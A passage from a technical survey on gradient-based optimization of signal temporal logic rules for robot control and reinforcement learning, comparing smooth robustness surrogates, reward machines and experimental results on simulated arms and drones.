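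Gradient descent can get stuck for the same reason. In an example by Uzun and colleagues, a vehicle travels between two points eight units apart through nine waypoints. Neighboring waypoints can be at most 1.5 units apart, and at least one waypoint must lie inside a circle. The second waypoint starts nearest to the circle, so the gradient of a sharp softmax-mean score acts almost entirely on that one. But the second waypoint cannot reach the circle because it must stay within 1.5 units of the first, which is fixed. The optimization ends without meeting the rule, although a later waypoint could have met it. With their generalized-mean score, the gradient pushes every waypoint toward the circle, the nearest one most strongly, and one eventually enters it.

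To rule this out, Varnai and Dimarogonas define a *shadow-lifting* property, which requires that when all the terms of an "and" are equal and nonzero, raising any one of them raises the score. They prove that a smooth "and" has this property if it is idempotent and treats all its inputs alike. The derivative of the score with respect to each of $M$ equal terms is then exactly $1/M$.

Their learning test gave mixed results. A simulated robot had to keep visiting two nearby regions, each at least once every four seconds, while an algorithm improved its controller by sampling variations. The operator they designed to lift the shadow reached satisfaction 20–25% sooner than the exact minimum. But with no hint about the right solution, the exact minimum led to a feasible one in 84% of 25 runs, against 60% for the new operator and 48% for AGM. With a weak hint, the exact minimum and the new operator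 succeeded in every run, and AGM in 28%. They suspect that AGM gives too much reward for large improvements in single terms, and that the learning method works poorly with AGM's jumps.

*Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) gives the most recent argument for spreading the gradient. When a run breaks an "always" rule, their score weights each violating moment in proportion to how far it breaks the rule. When the run keeps the rule, each moment's weight is inversely proportional to its margin, so the moments closest to breaking the rule get the most weight. They tested the score on a simulated quadrotor that must stay below 5 meters per second until it reaches a charging station, and the solver found a flight that satisfied the specification in 10 iterations. But that flight had only 41 moments, and spreading the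 gradient causes more trouble in longer runs.

### A brief violation in a long run

Suppose the arm crosses the edge of the zone for a third of a second and then waits just outside. As the wait gets longer, the number of moments that need no correction grows, but the number of violating moments stays the same.

The generalized mean and LSE can both reduce the weight on a violation, but in different ways. When a run breaks an "always" rule, the generalized mean gives no weight to the moments that keep it, but still divides by the total number of moments. If $k$ of $d$ moments are in violation at the same depth, their combined weight is $(k/d)^{1/q}$, where $q$ is the exponent of the mean. The gradient has the right direction but shrinks as $k/d$ falls, so other terms in the optimization, such as the penalty on effort, can outweigh it. The LSE weights always sum to 1, so any weight the violation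 loses goes to other moments. In a long run, most of the gradient then pushes the waiting arm farther from the zone, which does little to correct the incursion.

Damera and colleagues proved how much weight remains. Take an "always" rule over $m = k + N$ moments, in which $k$ violating moments share the lowest margin and the other $N$ lie higher by a gap $\Delta$. For a fair comparison, both surrogates get the same worst-case error $\varepsilon$, which means $\beta = \log m/\varepsilon$ for LSE and $\gamma = 2\varepsilon/(1 - 1/m)$ for sparsemax. The total weights on the violation are

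$$W_{\text{LSE}} = \frac{k}{k + N e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad W_{\text{sparsemax}} = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{k}{m} + \frac{kN\Delta}{m\gamma}\Big\}.$$

Under LSE, each of the other moments gets $e^{-\beta\Delta} = m^{-\Delta/\varepsilon}$ times the weight of a violating one. This factor shrinks as the run gets longer, but the number of moments grows, so the combined weight of the other moments is about $N^{1-\Delta/\varepsilon}$ times that of the violating one. As the run gets longer, the violation's share of the total weight therefore tends to zero if the gap $\Delta$ is smaller than the permitted error $\varepsilon$, and to 1 if the gap is larger.

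The sparsemax weights behave like water. Picture a row of connected columns, one per moment, each with its floor at the height of that moment's margin. Pour in an amount $\gamma$ of water. Each moment's weight is its share of the water. The $k$ lowest columns fill first, and they hold $k\Delta$ before the water reaches the floors of the others. If $k\Delta \ge \gamma$, the other columns stay dry and the violation has all the weight. Otherwise the rest of the water spreads evenly over all $m$ columns, which gives the second formula. The violation's weight is therefore at least

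$$\min\Big\{1, \frac{k\Delta}{\gamma}\Big\} \ \ge\ \min\Big\{1, \frac{k\Delta}{4\varepsilon}\Big\},$$

and the bound on the right does not depend on $N$. It also holds when the margins are unequal, as long as each of the other moments is at least $\Delta$ above every one of the $k$ violating moments.

For a case that can be worked by hand, let five moments lie 2 centimeters inside a forbidden zone and all the others 3 centimeters outside. The gap is 5 centimeters, and we allow an error of 10. Then $\Delta/\varepsilon = 1/2$, so under LSE each outside moment counts $1/\sqrt{m}$ as much as a violating one. In a run of 100 moments, the weight on the violation is

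$$\frac{5}{5 + 95/10} \approx 0.34,$$

and in a run of 10,000 it is $5/(5 + 9995/100) \approx 0.05$. For sparsemax, $\gamma$ is about 0.20 meters, and the five lowest columns can hold $5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$, so they take all the water in both runs. If only two moments are in violation, their columns hold 0.10, about half of the water:

| Moments in the run | LSE, 5 violating | Sparsemax, 5 violating | LSE, 2 violating | Sparsemax, 2 violating |
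|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

An engineer could fix LSE here by permitting an error of less than 5 centimeters, but the gap depends on the trajectory, so the engineer doesn't know it when choosing the error. Sparsemax keeps the full weight on the violation for any error up to about $k\Delta/2$. This range is wider than LSE's only if the violation lasts at least three moments. For a violation of a single moment, LSE can do better. If the gap is 1.5 times the permitted error, LSE's weight on the violation approaches 1 in very long runs, while sparsemax's approaches 0.75.

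### The arm that waits

Damera and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated seven-joint arm under the handover rule of the five-moment example. The person's zone is a ball 40 centimeters across. The arm must also keep its distance from the person, move slowly nearby, and finally hand over the part inside the zone. In the starting trajectories, the arm's hand overshoots 1 centimeter into the zone on its way to the part and stays inside for 18 or 19 samples, about a third of a second. It then waits half a centimeter outside the zone, next to the part, until the time window for the pick closes. The researchers lengthened only this wait, from 287 samples in a 10-second task to 3,787 in an 80-second one. The gap was 0.375 times the permitted error.

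Under LSE, the weight on the incursion fell from 0.216 to 0.036. With 18 equally deep samples, the formula would give a little over a third at 10 seconds. The measured weight is lower because most samples are shallower than the deepest one and count for less. Adjusted for this, the formula matches the measurements to within 5%. Under sparsemax, the weight stayed at 1.000 at every horizon.

The team then optimized the arm's torques, starting from incursions of 1 and 2 centimeters at 16 pairs of pick and handover locations. The table gives the median number of updates before the trajectory first satisfied the exact rule. The shifted LSE has the same gradient weights as the plain one, because the two differ by a constant.

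| Surrogate | Weight on the incursion, 10 s | Weight on the incursion, 80 s | Updates from 1 cm, at 10 / 20 / 40 s | Updates from 2 cm, at 10 / 20 / 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted LSE | 0.216 | 0.036 | 4.5 / 10 / 17 | 6 / 11 / 19.5 |
| Generalized mean ($p=0$, $q=1$) | 0.024 | 0.0024 | 3 / 5 / 5 | 6 / 11 / 7 |
| Generalized mean ($p=-10$, $q=10$) | 0.588 | 0.467 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sparsemax | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 2 |

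The number of updates under LSE grew with the wait, as the theorem suggests. The generalized mean with $q = 1$ put far less weight on the incursion than LSE did, but often repaired it sooner. One likely reason is that the solver rescales each step to a standard length, which makes up for a gradient that is small but points in the right direction. However, up to 4 of the 16 runs in a setting never satisfied the rule, and the medians exclude those runs.

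A steeper generalized mean, with $q = 10$, was as fast as sparsemax at all three horizons. Its weight has no floor, but it falls so slowly that a wait ten times as long reduces it by only about a fifth. A guaranteed floor therefore made no difference to the speed of repair in this experiment. But the arm satisfied the rule by a wider margin under sparsemax. After 100 updates on the 40-second task from the 1-centimeter incursion, the median exact robustness was 0.172 under sparsemax and 0.014 under the steep mean. The mean preserves only the sign of the robustness, so the solver can reduce effort by barely satisfying the rule.

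Plain LSE complicates the comparison. Its score was already positive on the starting trajectory, so the solver began by reducing effort alone, which apparently moved the arm out of the zone by accident. Plain LSE still took a median of 6 or 7 updates at every horizon.

Sparsemax's advantage also shrinks if we count updates until the solver's own smoothed constraint holds. The medians are then 10 to 20 updates for sparsemax and 12.5 to 29 for the shifted LSE. On the 40-second task, 3 of the 32 sparsemax runs never met their constraint because the score was too pessimistic.

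Damera and colleagues claim faster repair only for solvers that use first derivatives. A follow-up, *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), also gave the solver exact second derivatives, on a task where two arms share a hand-off zone. Starting from the previous plan, sparsemax and LSE then both needed 3 updates. With 200 time steps, sparsemax took 0.22 seconds and LSE took 4.13, because most of sparsemax's derivatives are zero and the software can skip them. Over a longer horizon, computing the second derivatives took 63 passes through the program instead of 1,204.

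### The costs of a concentrated gradient

Sparsemax is most pessimistic when several moments tie for the lowest margin. Suppose that a robot's five closest moments all clear an obstacle by 5 centimeters, and that the other 9,995 moments of the run are at least 25 centimeters away. With the same permitted error of 10 centimeters, the sparsemax score is

$$0.05 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{5}\Big) \approx 0.05 - 0.08 = -0.03,$$

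while the LSE minimum gives $0.05 - 0.1 \times \log 5/\log 10000 \approx +0.03$. A solver would therefore reject this safe run under sparsemax and accept it under LSE. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the pessimism, but it also makes the gradient change more abruptly from one update to the next.

Another drawback is that a moment above the water level has a derivative of exactly zero, so the gradient doesn't show when that moment is about to become critical. In the hand-worked case with five violating moments, all the others are only 3 centimeters outside the zone, and none of them affects the gradient. An update that moves the five moments out could push another part of the path in, and the gradient would reflect this only after the update. In a nested rule, a zero at an inner operator also makes the moment's derivative zero for every operator above it. LSE always gives such moments some weight.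 A generalized mean gives them none while the run breaks an "always" rule, but once the run keeps the rule, it gives the most weight to the moments closest to breaking it.

Concentration can also be harmful in an "eventually" or in the outer maximum of an "until", where the weight goes to the most promising witness. If that witness leads the next best by $\gamma$ or more, sparsemax gives it all the weight. In the nine-waypoint problem, the second waypoint would then again be the only one to move, and it can't reach the circle. A larger $\gamma$ spreads the weight over more witnesses but makes the score more pessimistic. The theorem guarantees that weight stays on the leading witnesses, but not that the agent can reach them.

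Even a well-distributed gradient only improves the plan that the optimizer starts from. In *STL-SVPIO*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated vehicle the task of visiting several goals in a cluttered field within 600 time steps. Plain gradient descent on the robustness failed, which they attribute to local optima and sensitivity to the starting plan. Their own method, which uses the same kind of gradient but improves ten plans at once and pushes them apart to explore different routes, solved the task.

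## How does the gradient reach the agent's policy?

The solvers in the last section adjusted a plan, which is a fixed list of actions for one starting point. A policy also has to act in situations that never came up in training, so training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ instead. Researchers use "optimizing robustness" for two ways of doing this. *Backpropagation through the dynamics* differentiates the robustness score through a model of the environment, back to $\theta$. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, the reward for each run is its robustness, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no derivative of the score or the environment.

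### Differentiating through every step

Write $u_t = \mu_\theta(s_t)$ for the policy's action and $s_{t+1} = D(s_t, u_t)$ for the *dynamics*, the function that gives the next state. Changing $\theta$ changes every action directly. It also changes the later states, and these change the later actions again. The chain rule adds up all these effects:

$$\nabla_\theta \tilde\rho = \sum_{t} \frac{\partial \tilde\rho}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{d s_t}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{d s_{t+1}}{d\theta} = A_t\,\frac{d s_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial u_t}\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial \theta}, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial D}{\partial s_t} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial u_t}\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial s_t}.$$

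The gradient weights from the last section enter through $\partial\tilde\rho/\partial s_t$. The matrix $A_t$ describes how a small change in the state at step $t$ affects the state at step $t+1$, so the effect of the action at step $k$ on the state at step $t$ contains the product $A_{t-1}\cdots A_{k+1}$.

Suppose the robot arm enters the forbidden zone at moment 300 because it turned too early at moment 50. On its way back to moment 50, the correction is multiplied by 249 factors. If each factor is 0.95, only about three millionths of the correction arrives, whereas factors of 1.05 make it grow about 190,000-fold.

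Recurrent neural networks have the same problem. *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2024) treats one step of the dynamics together with the policy as a recurrent unit, repeated for every step of the rule's horizon. Its remedy resembles dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. For each update, the method chooses a few time steps at which the policy still depends on $\theta$ and inserts the actions recorded in the forward run at all other steps. In a small example that ends at step 6, the policy stays active at steps 0, 1 and 3, and recorded actions fill in steps 2, 4 and 5. This made it possible to train on tasks of up to 1,500 steps. However, freezing an action removes only the policy's part of $A_t$. If the physics amplifies small shifts, $\partial D/\partial s_t$ still does so at every step.

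Hashemi and colleagues also show why the exact score is risky. In one example, an update along the gradient at the critical moment moves a parameter from 0.497 to 0.507. A different moment then becomes critical, and the robustness drops from 8.09 to −6.15. Their algorithm therefore tries the exact score first, shortens the step if the robustness doesn't improve, and switches to a smooth surrogate if that fails too.

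*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) advises using such gradients only when the step-to-step matrix has small eigenvalues, meaning that it doesn't stretch a shift much. Otherwise it recommends black-box methods, which estimate the same gradient from scores alone.

### When the simulator's derivatives mislead

Contact makes a robot's outcomes change abruptly, as when a thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to a step function. An attempt passes and scores 1 if $\theta + w \ge 0$, and otherwise scores 0, where $w$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. At $\theta = 0$, half of the attempts pass, and the pass rate rises by about 0.40 per unit of $\theta$. But the slope of every attempt's score is zero, so the average of the simulator's derivatives is zero too.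 Because the derivatives are identical across samples, the samples give no sign of the error.

Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp, which makes the average gradient correct in theory, but in practice almost every sample misses the ramp. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias* and compare it to a quantity that is usually 0 but occasionally very large. If the quantity equals 1,000 once in a thousand draws, its mean is 1, yet a batch of 100 draws contains only zeros about 90% of the time.

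The same trade-off arises when engineers smooth the dynamics by hand. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) trains policies for systems that switch between modes, for example when a timer resets. It blends the two modes with the weight $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh(\kappa I(s)))$, where $I(s)$ is positive in one mode and negative in the other. A larger $\kappa$ follows the real switch more closely but leaves a useful gradient in a narrower band of states. The loss is $\max(0, 0.5 - \tilde\rho)$, averaged over many starting points. Runs that score at least 0.5 add nothing to the gradient, so training concentrates on the harder starting points.

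A smooth model can still be wrong about the world. In *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liu, Nishioka and Belta start without knowing the dynamics and learn them from recorded runs. Training a policy on one learned model would mean assuming that model is correct everywhere, so they apply dropout to it, which gives each simulated run a slightly different version. They improve the policy's average robustness over 200 such runs, then run the new policy on the robot, add the data and retrain the model. For a simulated arm, the whole process took 180 runs.

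Kapoor and colleagues also learn the dynamics with a neural network, but they use it only to predict where candidate action sequences lead and don't differentiate through it. An evolutionary search keeps the sequences with the highest exact robustness. The controller executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

### Robustness as a reward

For reinforcement learning, the policy draws its actions at random from a distribution $p_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)$. The probability of a whole trajectory $\xi$ is then

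$$p_\theta(\xi) = p(s_1)\prod_t p_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t).$$

Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient of the expected reward $R$ becomes an average over sampled runs:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\xi)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R(\xi) - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment terms disappear from the gradient because they don't contain $\theta$. The result is the REINFORCE form of the *policy gradient*. The *baseline* $b$ is a reference score, such as the average, that reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. The reward doesn't need to be smooth, so it can be the exact robustness, which has corners, or even a plain pass or fail. This avoids the false passes that a smooth surrogate like log-sum-exp can produce.

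In the step-function task at $\theta = 0$, each attempt contributes its score times $w$. The average is 0.40, the slope that the simulator's derivatives missed. The variance of one attempt's contribution is 0.34, and subtracting a baseline of 0.5 reduces it to 0.09. At $\theta = -4$, only about 3 attempts in 100,000 pass, so almost every batch contains only failures. Rewarding the robustness $\theta + w$ would still indicate which way to change $\theta$.

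The estimator's main drawback is noise, which gets worse with longer runs. The estimator multiplies one score for the whole run by a sum over all the actions, so a good action in a bad run is penalized along with the bad ones.

| | Backpropagation through the dynamics | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Must be known | differentiable dynamics and score | sampled runs, their scores and the policy's action probabilities |
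| Bias | none if the dynamics and score are smooth; wrong at jumps | none for the environment that produced the runs |
| Variance | usually low, but can explode in stiff or chaotic systems | usually high |
| Effect of a wrong model | misdirects the policy | the same if the runs come from a simulator, none if they come from the real system |

The two estimates can also be mixed. If $V_0$ is the variance of the policy gradient and $V_1$ that of the simulator's gradient, the standard choice gives the simulator's gradient a weight of $V_0/(V_0 + V_1)$. This fails in the step-function task, where the simulator's gradient has no variance and so gets all the weight. Suh and colleagues limit its weight when the two estimates disagree too much. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found that this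 limit needs tuning for each task. They instead check whether the scores in a batch vary more than the gradients can account for. If so, they use only the policy gradient.

Onoda and colleagues also found that weighting the two estimates by variance at each time step worked well on standard robotics tasks, without any test for jumps. This suggests that jumps matter less than the step function implies, and they conclude that controlling variance often matters more in practice.

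### What the current state leaves out

Most reinforcement learning methods assume the *Markov property*, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to the next action and its reward. Temporal rules break this assumption. For example, the coding agent must not deploy until a reviewer approves. At step 20, the code and test results may look the same whether the approval came at step 5 or never came. Deploying violates the rule only if the approval never came, but a policy that receives just the current state has to treat both cases the same way.

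A better gradient can't fix this, because no setting of $\theta$ gives a memoryless policy the right behavior. The policy-gradient formula stays valid when the reward depends on the whole run, but many other learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, predict future reward from the current state. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that a history-dependent reward can make such algorithms unstable or even make them diverge.

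The most direct remedy is to include the recent past in the state. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for rules of the form "always $\varphi$" and "eventually $\varphi$". The agent then needs only enough history to evaluate $\varphi$, plus a few steps to allow for delays. But the 900-step rule from the first section would still require 900 past states, or 9,000 numbers for a robot with ten sensors.

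Wang and colleagues also split the score into a reward for each step. For "eventually", they approximate the maximum with log-sum-exp, drop the logarithm and reward $e^{\beta r_t}$ at step $t$, where $r_t$ is 1 if $\varphi$ holds despite delays up to a set limit, and 0 otherwise. They state that the best policy for this reward approaches the best one for the original goal as $\beta$ grows. But because $r_t$ is always 0 or 1, for any $\beta$ the total reward depends only on how many steps pass. A policy with a 20% chance of passing at each of ten steps would get a higher expected reward than one that is certain to pass at one step, although the second always satisfies "eventually".

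A recurrent policy can learn what to remember, which is why Liu and colleagues use one. Hashemi and colleagues give their policy the current time as an input. In a deterministic simulator, the time and the state reveal much of what has happened, but the coding agent can't infer from the time whether the reviewer has approved.

### A memory built from the rule

For "never do X until Y", the agent only needs to remember which of three states an automaton is in: *waiting*, *released* or *violated*. The automaton starts in *waiting* and updates after every step.

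| State | Events at this step | Next state | Reward for weak until | Reward for strong until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | neither X nor Y | waiting | 0 | 0 |
| waiting | Y without X | released | 0 | +1 |
| waiting | X, with or without Y | violated | −1 | 0 |
| released | any | released | 0 | 0 |
| violated | any | violated | 0 | 0 |

A *reward machine* is an automaton whose transitions carry rewards. The policy becomes $p_\theta(u_t \mid s_t, q_t)$, where $q_t$ is the machine's state, and the pair $(s_t, q_t)$ contains what the agent needs to know about the rule. If rewards count equally at all times, the expected total reward is the probability of keeping the rule for strong until, and the negative of the probability of breaking it for weak until. An agent that does nothing gets the best possible weak-until reward, so weak until also needs a reward for the task. Reinforcement learning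 works despite the jumps between machine states, but gradients can't backpropagate through them unless a differentiable automaton smooths them.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a similar machine for an agent that must pick up a key and then open a door. Its three states are "no key", "has key" and "door open". It has no violated state because the agent can't open the door without the key, whereas a coding agent may well be able to deploy without approval. Short STL formulas define the events that move the machine from one state to the next. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues advise against using the robustness of a long-horizon rule as a reward at every step, because robustness is a poor guide to the final verdict until the run ends.

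The rewards in such a machine must still be chosen carefully. In the cart-and-pole task, the cart earned 2 points per step after reaching region A and 10 per step in region B, but some policies reached A and never went on to B. A second machine was added that ended the run if the cart stayed on the left side for 300 steps.

A machine with only three states ignores margins and can't measure time. Bozkurt and colleagues add margins and timing. One of their examples requires an agent to eventually reach a region and to return within one time unit whenever it later leaves. Each departure starts a new clock, so the machine keeps a list of clocks. Near the region's edge, the machine assigns a probability to the agent being inside. The reward at each step is 0.1 times the total probability that every obligation is currently in order.

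In the paper's worked run, the agent first commits to staying in the region and earns 0.1. It then moves close to the edge, where the probability of being inside is 0.6. Half of the remaining 0.4 stays with the state that detects later departures, and the other half starts a clock. The reward falls to 0.08. On the edge itself, more probability moves to clocks and the reward falls to 0.07. When the agent returns well inside, one clock has passed its limit, and the 0.1 of probability still on it is permanently lost. The other clock is still within its limit, so the reward recovers, but only to 0.09.

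Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1. But that return requires the full reward at every step, so a policy that has to travel before it can satisfy "eventually reach the goal" can't achieve it. The list of clocks has a fixed capacity, 50 entries in their experiments, and exceeding it counts as failure. Policies using their machines learned a timed task better than policies with stacked histories or recurrent memory, but the latter trained on robustness as their reward, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the memory from that of the reward.

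### Choosing the witness in advance

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) turns a rule into a schedule before the agent acts. For strong until, it chooses a time $\tau$ at which Y should hold, then splits the rule into a subgoal, "Y holds at $\tau$", and a constraint, "no X up to $\tau$". With $\tau = 40$, the handover arm must be holding the part at step 40 and must stay out of the zone through that step. The chosen $\tau$ is the witness, which TGPO fixes before the run, whereas the robustness formula finds the best witness afterward.

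The agent's state also includes the time, the number of completed subgoals and a flag for each constraint that shows whether the agent has broken it. At every step, the agent earns a reward based on the margin of its current subgoal. It gets a bonus for completing a subgoal, another for completing all subgoals without a violation, and a penalty for breaking a constraint. The reward at the final step also includes the robustness of the whole run. A standard policy-gradient method trains the policy, which receives the schedule as an input.

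TGPO searches for good schedules using the *critic*, a network that predicts the total reward from the starting state and a proposed schedule. It samples schedules with Metropolis–Hastings, a random walk that spends more time where the predicted reward is high. The critic is unreliable early in training, so TGPO also tries random schedules and reuses the best ones found so far.

Meng and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them in their simplest environment. With robustness as the only reward, the agent succeeded in 12% of tests, even though it had the clock and the flags. Adding the constraint penalty and the margin-based reward raised the success rate to 85%. Removing the flags lowered it to 48%, and removing the clock as well lowered it to 11%. The agent therefore needed both the memory and the frequent rewards.

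A schedule can be stricter than the original rule. If the arm picks up the part at step 25, the schedule still requires it to stay out of the zone until step 40. TGPO also leaves out rules that contain "or", which includes weak until. Covering weak until would take an extra yes-or-no choice, made in advance, about whether Y will happen. That works if the agent controls Y, as when it picks up a part, but the agent can't schedule a reviewer's approval.

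## What have control and robotics experiments shown?

*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test so far of training a policy on a smoothed temporal rule. Its method, STL-SVPG, differentiates the smoothed robustness of whole simulated runs and trains 64 policies at once. It succeeded in 87.67% of trials on a rule of the form "never do X until Y", while three standard reinforcement learning methods almost never succeeded. STL-SVPG mostly failed on tasks in which a drone has to hit a ball or knock out pillars.

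### How STL-SVPG trains

In each iteration, every policy runs a batch of $E$ simulated episodes from random starting conditions. Log-sum-exp smooths the robustness $\tilde\rho_e$ of each episode $e$, and a differentiable physics simulator, MuJoCo MJX, supplies the derivative of that score with respect to each action $u_{e,t}$. The chain rule then gives a direction for the parameters $\theta_i$ of policy $i$:

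$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_t \Big(\frac{\partial u_{e,t}}{\partial \theta_i}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \tilde\rho_e}{\partial u_{e,t}}.$$

This calculation holds the policy's recorded observations fixed. If an action at step 50 changes, the later states change too, but the gradient leaves out how the policy would react to them, so it approximates the full gradient.

The policies do not simply follow their own gradients. They exchange them through *Stein variational gradient descent*, the technique that STL-SVPIO uses to push its ten plans apart. With $N = 64$ policies, each update is

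$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[K_{ij}\,\frac{\hat g_j}{\alpha} + \nabla_{\theta_j} K_{ij}\Big], \qquad K_{ij} = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|u_i - u_j\|^2}{h}\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the actions that the two policies choose on the same batch of observations. If they choose identical actions, the weight $K_{ij}$ is 1, and policy $i$ uses all of policy $j$'s gradient. If the squared difference between their actions is $3h$, the weight drops to 0.05. The second term in the bracket pushes similar policies apart so that they don't all settle on one solution. A higher temperature $\alpha$ gives this repulsion more influence. After training, the researchers pick one policy based on its results on separate validation cases.

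### The Unlock task

In Unlock, a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, has to stay in region A for 0.6 seconds, which unlocks region Q. It must then enter Q within 2 seconds and fly home, and the whole task has to fit into 10 seconds. Before the unlocking, it must stay out of Q. As a formula, this is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\psi &= \mathbf{G}_{[0,0.6]}(A \wedge \neg Q)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0.6,2.6]}(Q \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\mathsf{Home}),\\
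\varphi &= \mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\,\mathsf{Safe}\ \wedge\ (\neg Q\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,9.4]}\ \psi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The witness is the moment the stay in A begins. The until operator keeps the drone out of Q up to that moment, and the first part of $\psi$ keeps it out for the next 0.6 seconds. The until is strong, which suits the task because the drone can do the unlocking itself. At 100 actions per second, the horizon is about 1,000 steps.

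The other tasks are less like an until rule. In Random Cue, a signal visible for one second indicates one of two regions. The robot has to stay out of that region for the next second and then spend half a second inside it before a 5-second deadline. Two ping-pong tasks require a drone or a robot arm to knock an incoming ball into a target. In Pillar Pull, a drone has to remove any two of the five pillars under a plate without toppling the plate or the block on top of it.

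Zheng and colleagues compared STL-SVPG with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method; SAC, which also learns to predict future reward; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. These three methods trained on dense rewards that the researchers developed for each task with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The rewards increase with partial progress and completion, and decrease with effort and unsafe states. PPO and SAC got as many simulation steps as all 64 STL-SVPG policies combined. TD-MPC2 got the same training time on the graphics processor, which allowed it fewer steps.

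The table gives the percentage of episodes with positive exact robustness, averaged over six training runs with 1,000 new starting conditions each. The third and fourth columns show ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of STL-SVPG.

| Task | STL-SVPG | Single policy | Dense reward instead of robustness | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, Unlock | 87.67 | 0 | 45.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
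| Drone, Random Cue | 71.93 | 68.63 | 66.07 | 13.98 | 19.53 | 74.33 |
| Drone, ping-pong | 11.30 | 4.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone, Pillar Pull | 5.35 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Arm, Random Cue | 99.98 | 93.22 | – | 83.33 | 25.00 | 96.72 |
| Arm, ping-pong | 35.78 | 7.78 | – | 0 | 6.70 | 0.32 |

TD-MPC2's 0.02% success rate on Unlock is one success in 6,000 episodes. Its lead on the drone's Random Cue is small compared with the 17-point spread between its training runs. Averages can also hide how a method fails. PPO averaged 83.33% on the arm's Random Cue with a standard deviation of 40.82, which is what five perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

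PPO and SAC scored zero on Unlock because they could not learn from these particular rewards. No baseline received the robustness itself as a reward, so the results don't rule out reinforcement learning for such rules. TGPO, with its schedule and memory flags, also trains with PPO. Meng and colleagues report that TGPO improved the success rate by an average of 31.6% over the best baseline. They tested it in five simulated environments, from simple motion in a plane to a four-legged robot with 29 state variables. Zheng and colleagues discuss TGPO but did not run it on their own tasks.

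Researchers had already trained policies through smoothed robustness when Meng and Fan tested neural predictive control in 2023 on six tasks, including driving near intersections and steering a ship. On the hard tasks, it followed the rule 20–40% more often than the next best method. On tasks with simple dynamics or simple rules, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. The tested controller included a backup policy that searches over sampled actions whenever the network's predicted trajectory would break the rule.

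### Which part of the method matters?

STL-SVPG differs from the baselines in its objective, but it also uses the simulator's derivatives and a population of policies. Of these three, replacing the objective reduced success the least on Unlock. When Zheng and colleagues kept the optimizer and the population but replaced robustness with the dense reward, success fell from 87.67% to 45.17%, with a standard deviation of 33 points across the six runs. PPO with a dense reward never succeeded. When they also replaced the simulator's derivatives with finite differences, which estimate a gradient by making small changes and comparing scores, success was at most 0.47% on any of the three tasks they tried. A single policy that followed the robustness gradient never succeeded on Unlock.

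The order is reversed on drone ping-pong, where the single policy succeeded in 4.03% of episodes and the dense reward never produced a success. This is possibly because the dense reward is given for local progress, such as getting near the ball, whereas the robustness gradient depends on where the ball ends up.

However, the single policy in this comparison ran only as many episodes per iteration as one member of the population, so it received 1/64 of the simulated experience. It also had only one chance of a lucky start, whereas STL-SVPG can use the best of 64 policies. A fairer test, which Zheng and colleagues did not run, would train 64 policies separately and pick the best. If one policy in twenty learned Unlock when trained alone, six single runs would all fail with a probability of $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$, but a group of 64 would contain at least one success with a probability of $1 -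 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$. The published numbers therefore fit the explanation that STL-SVPG benefits from having more attempts about as well as they fit the claim that interaction between the policies improves learning.

The population does find different solutions. In another task, a drone can fly either from A to C or from B to D. All six training runs kept both routes, with an average of 34 policies taking one and 30 taking the other, and the policy selected at the end succeeded in 99.65% of episodes. Separately trained policies might have split similarly, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

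### Contact and real drones

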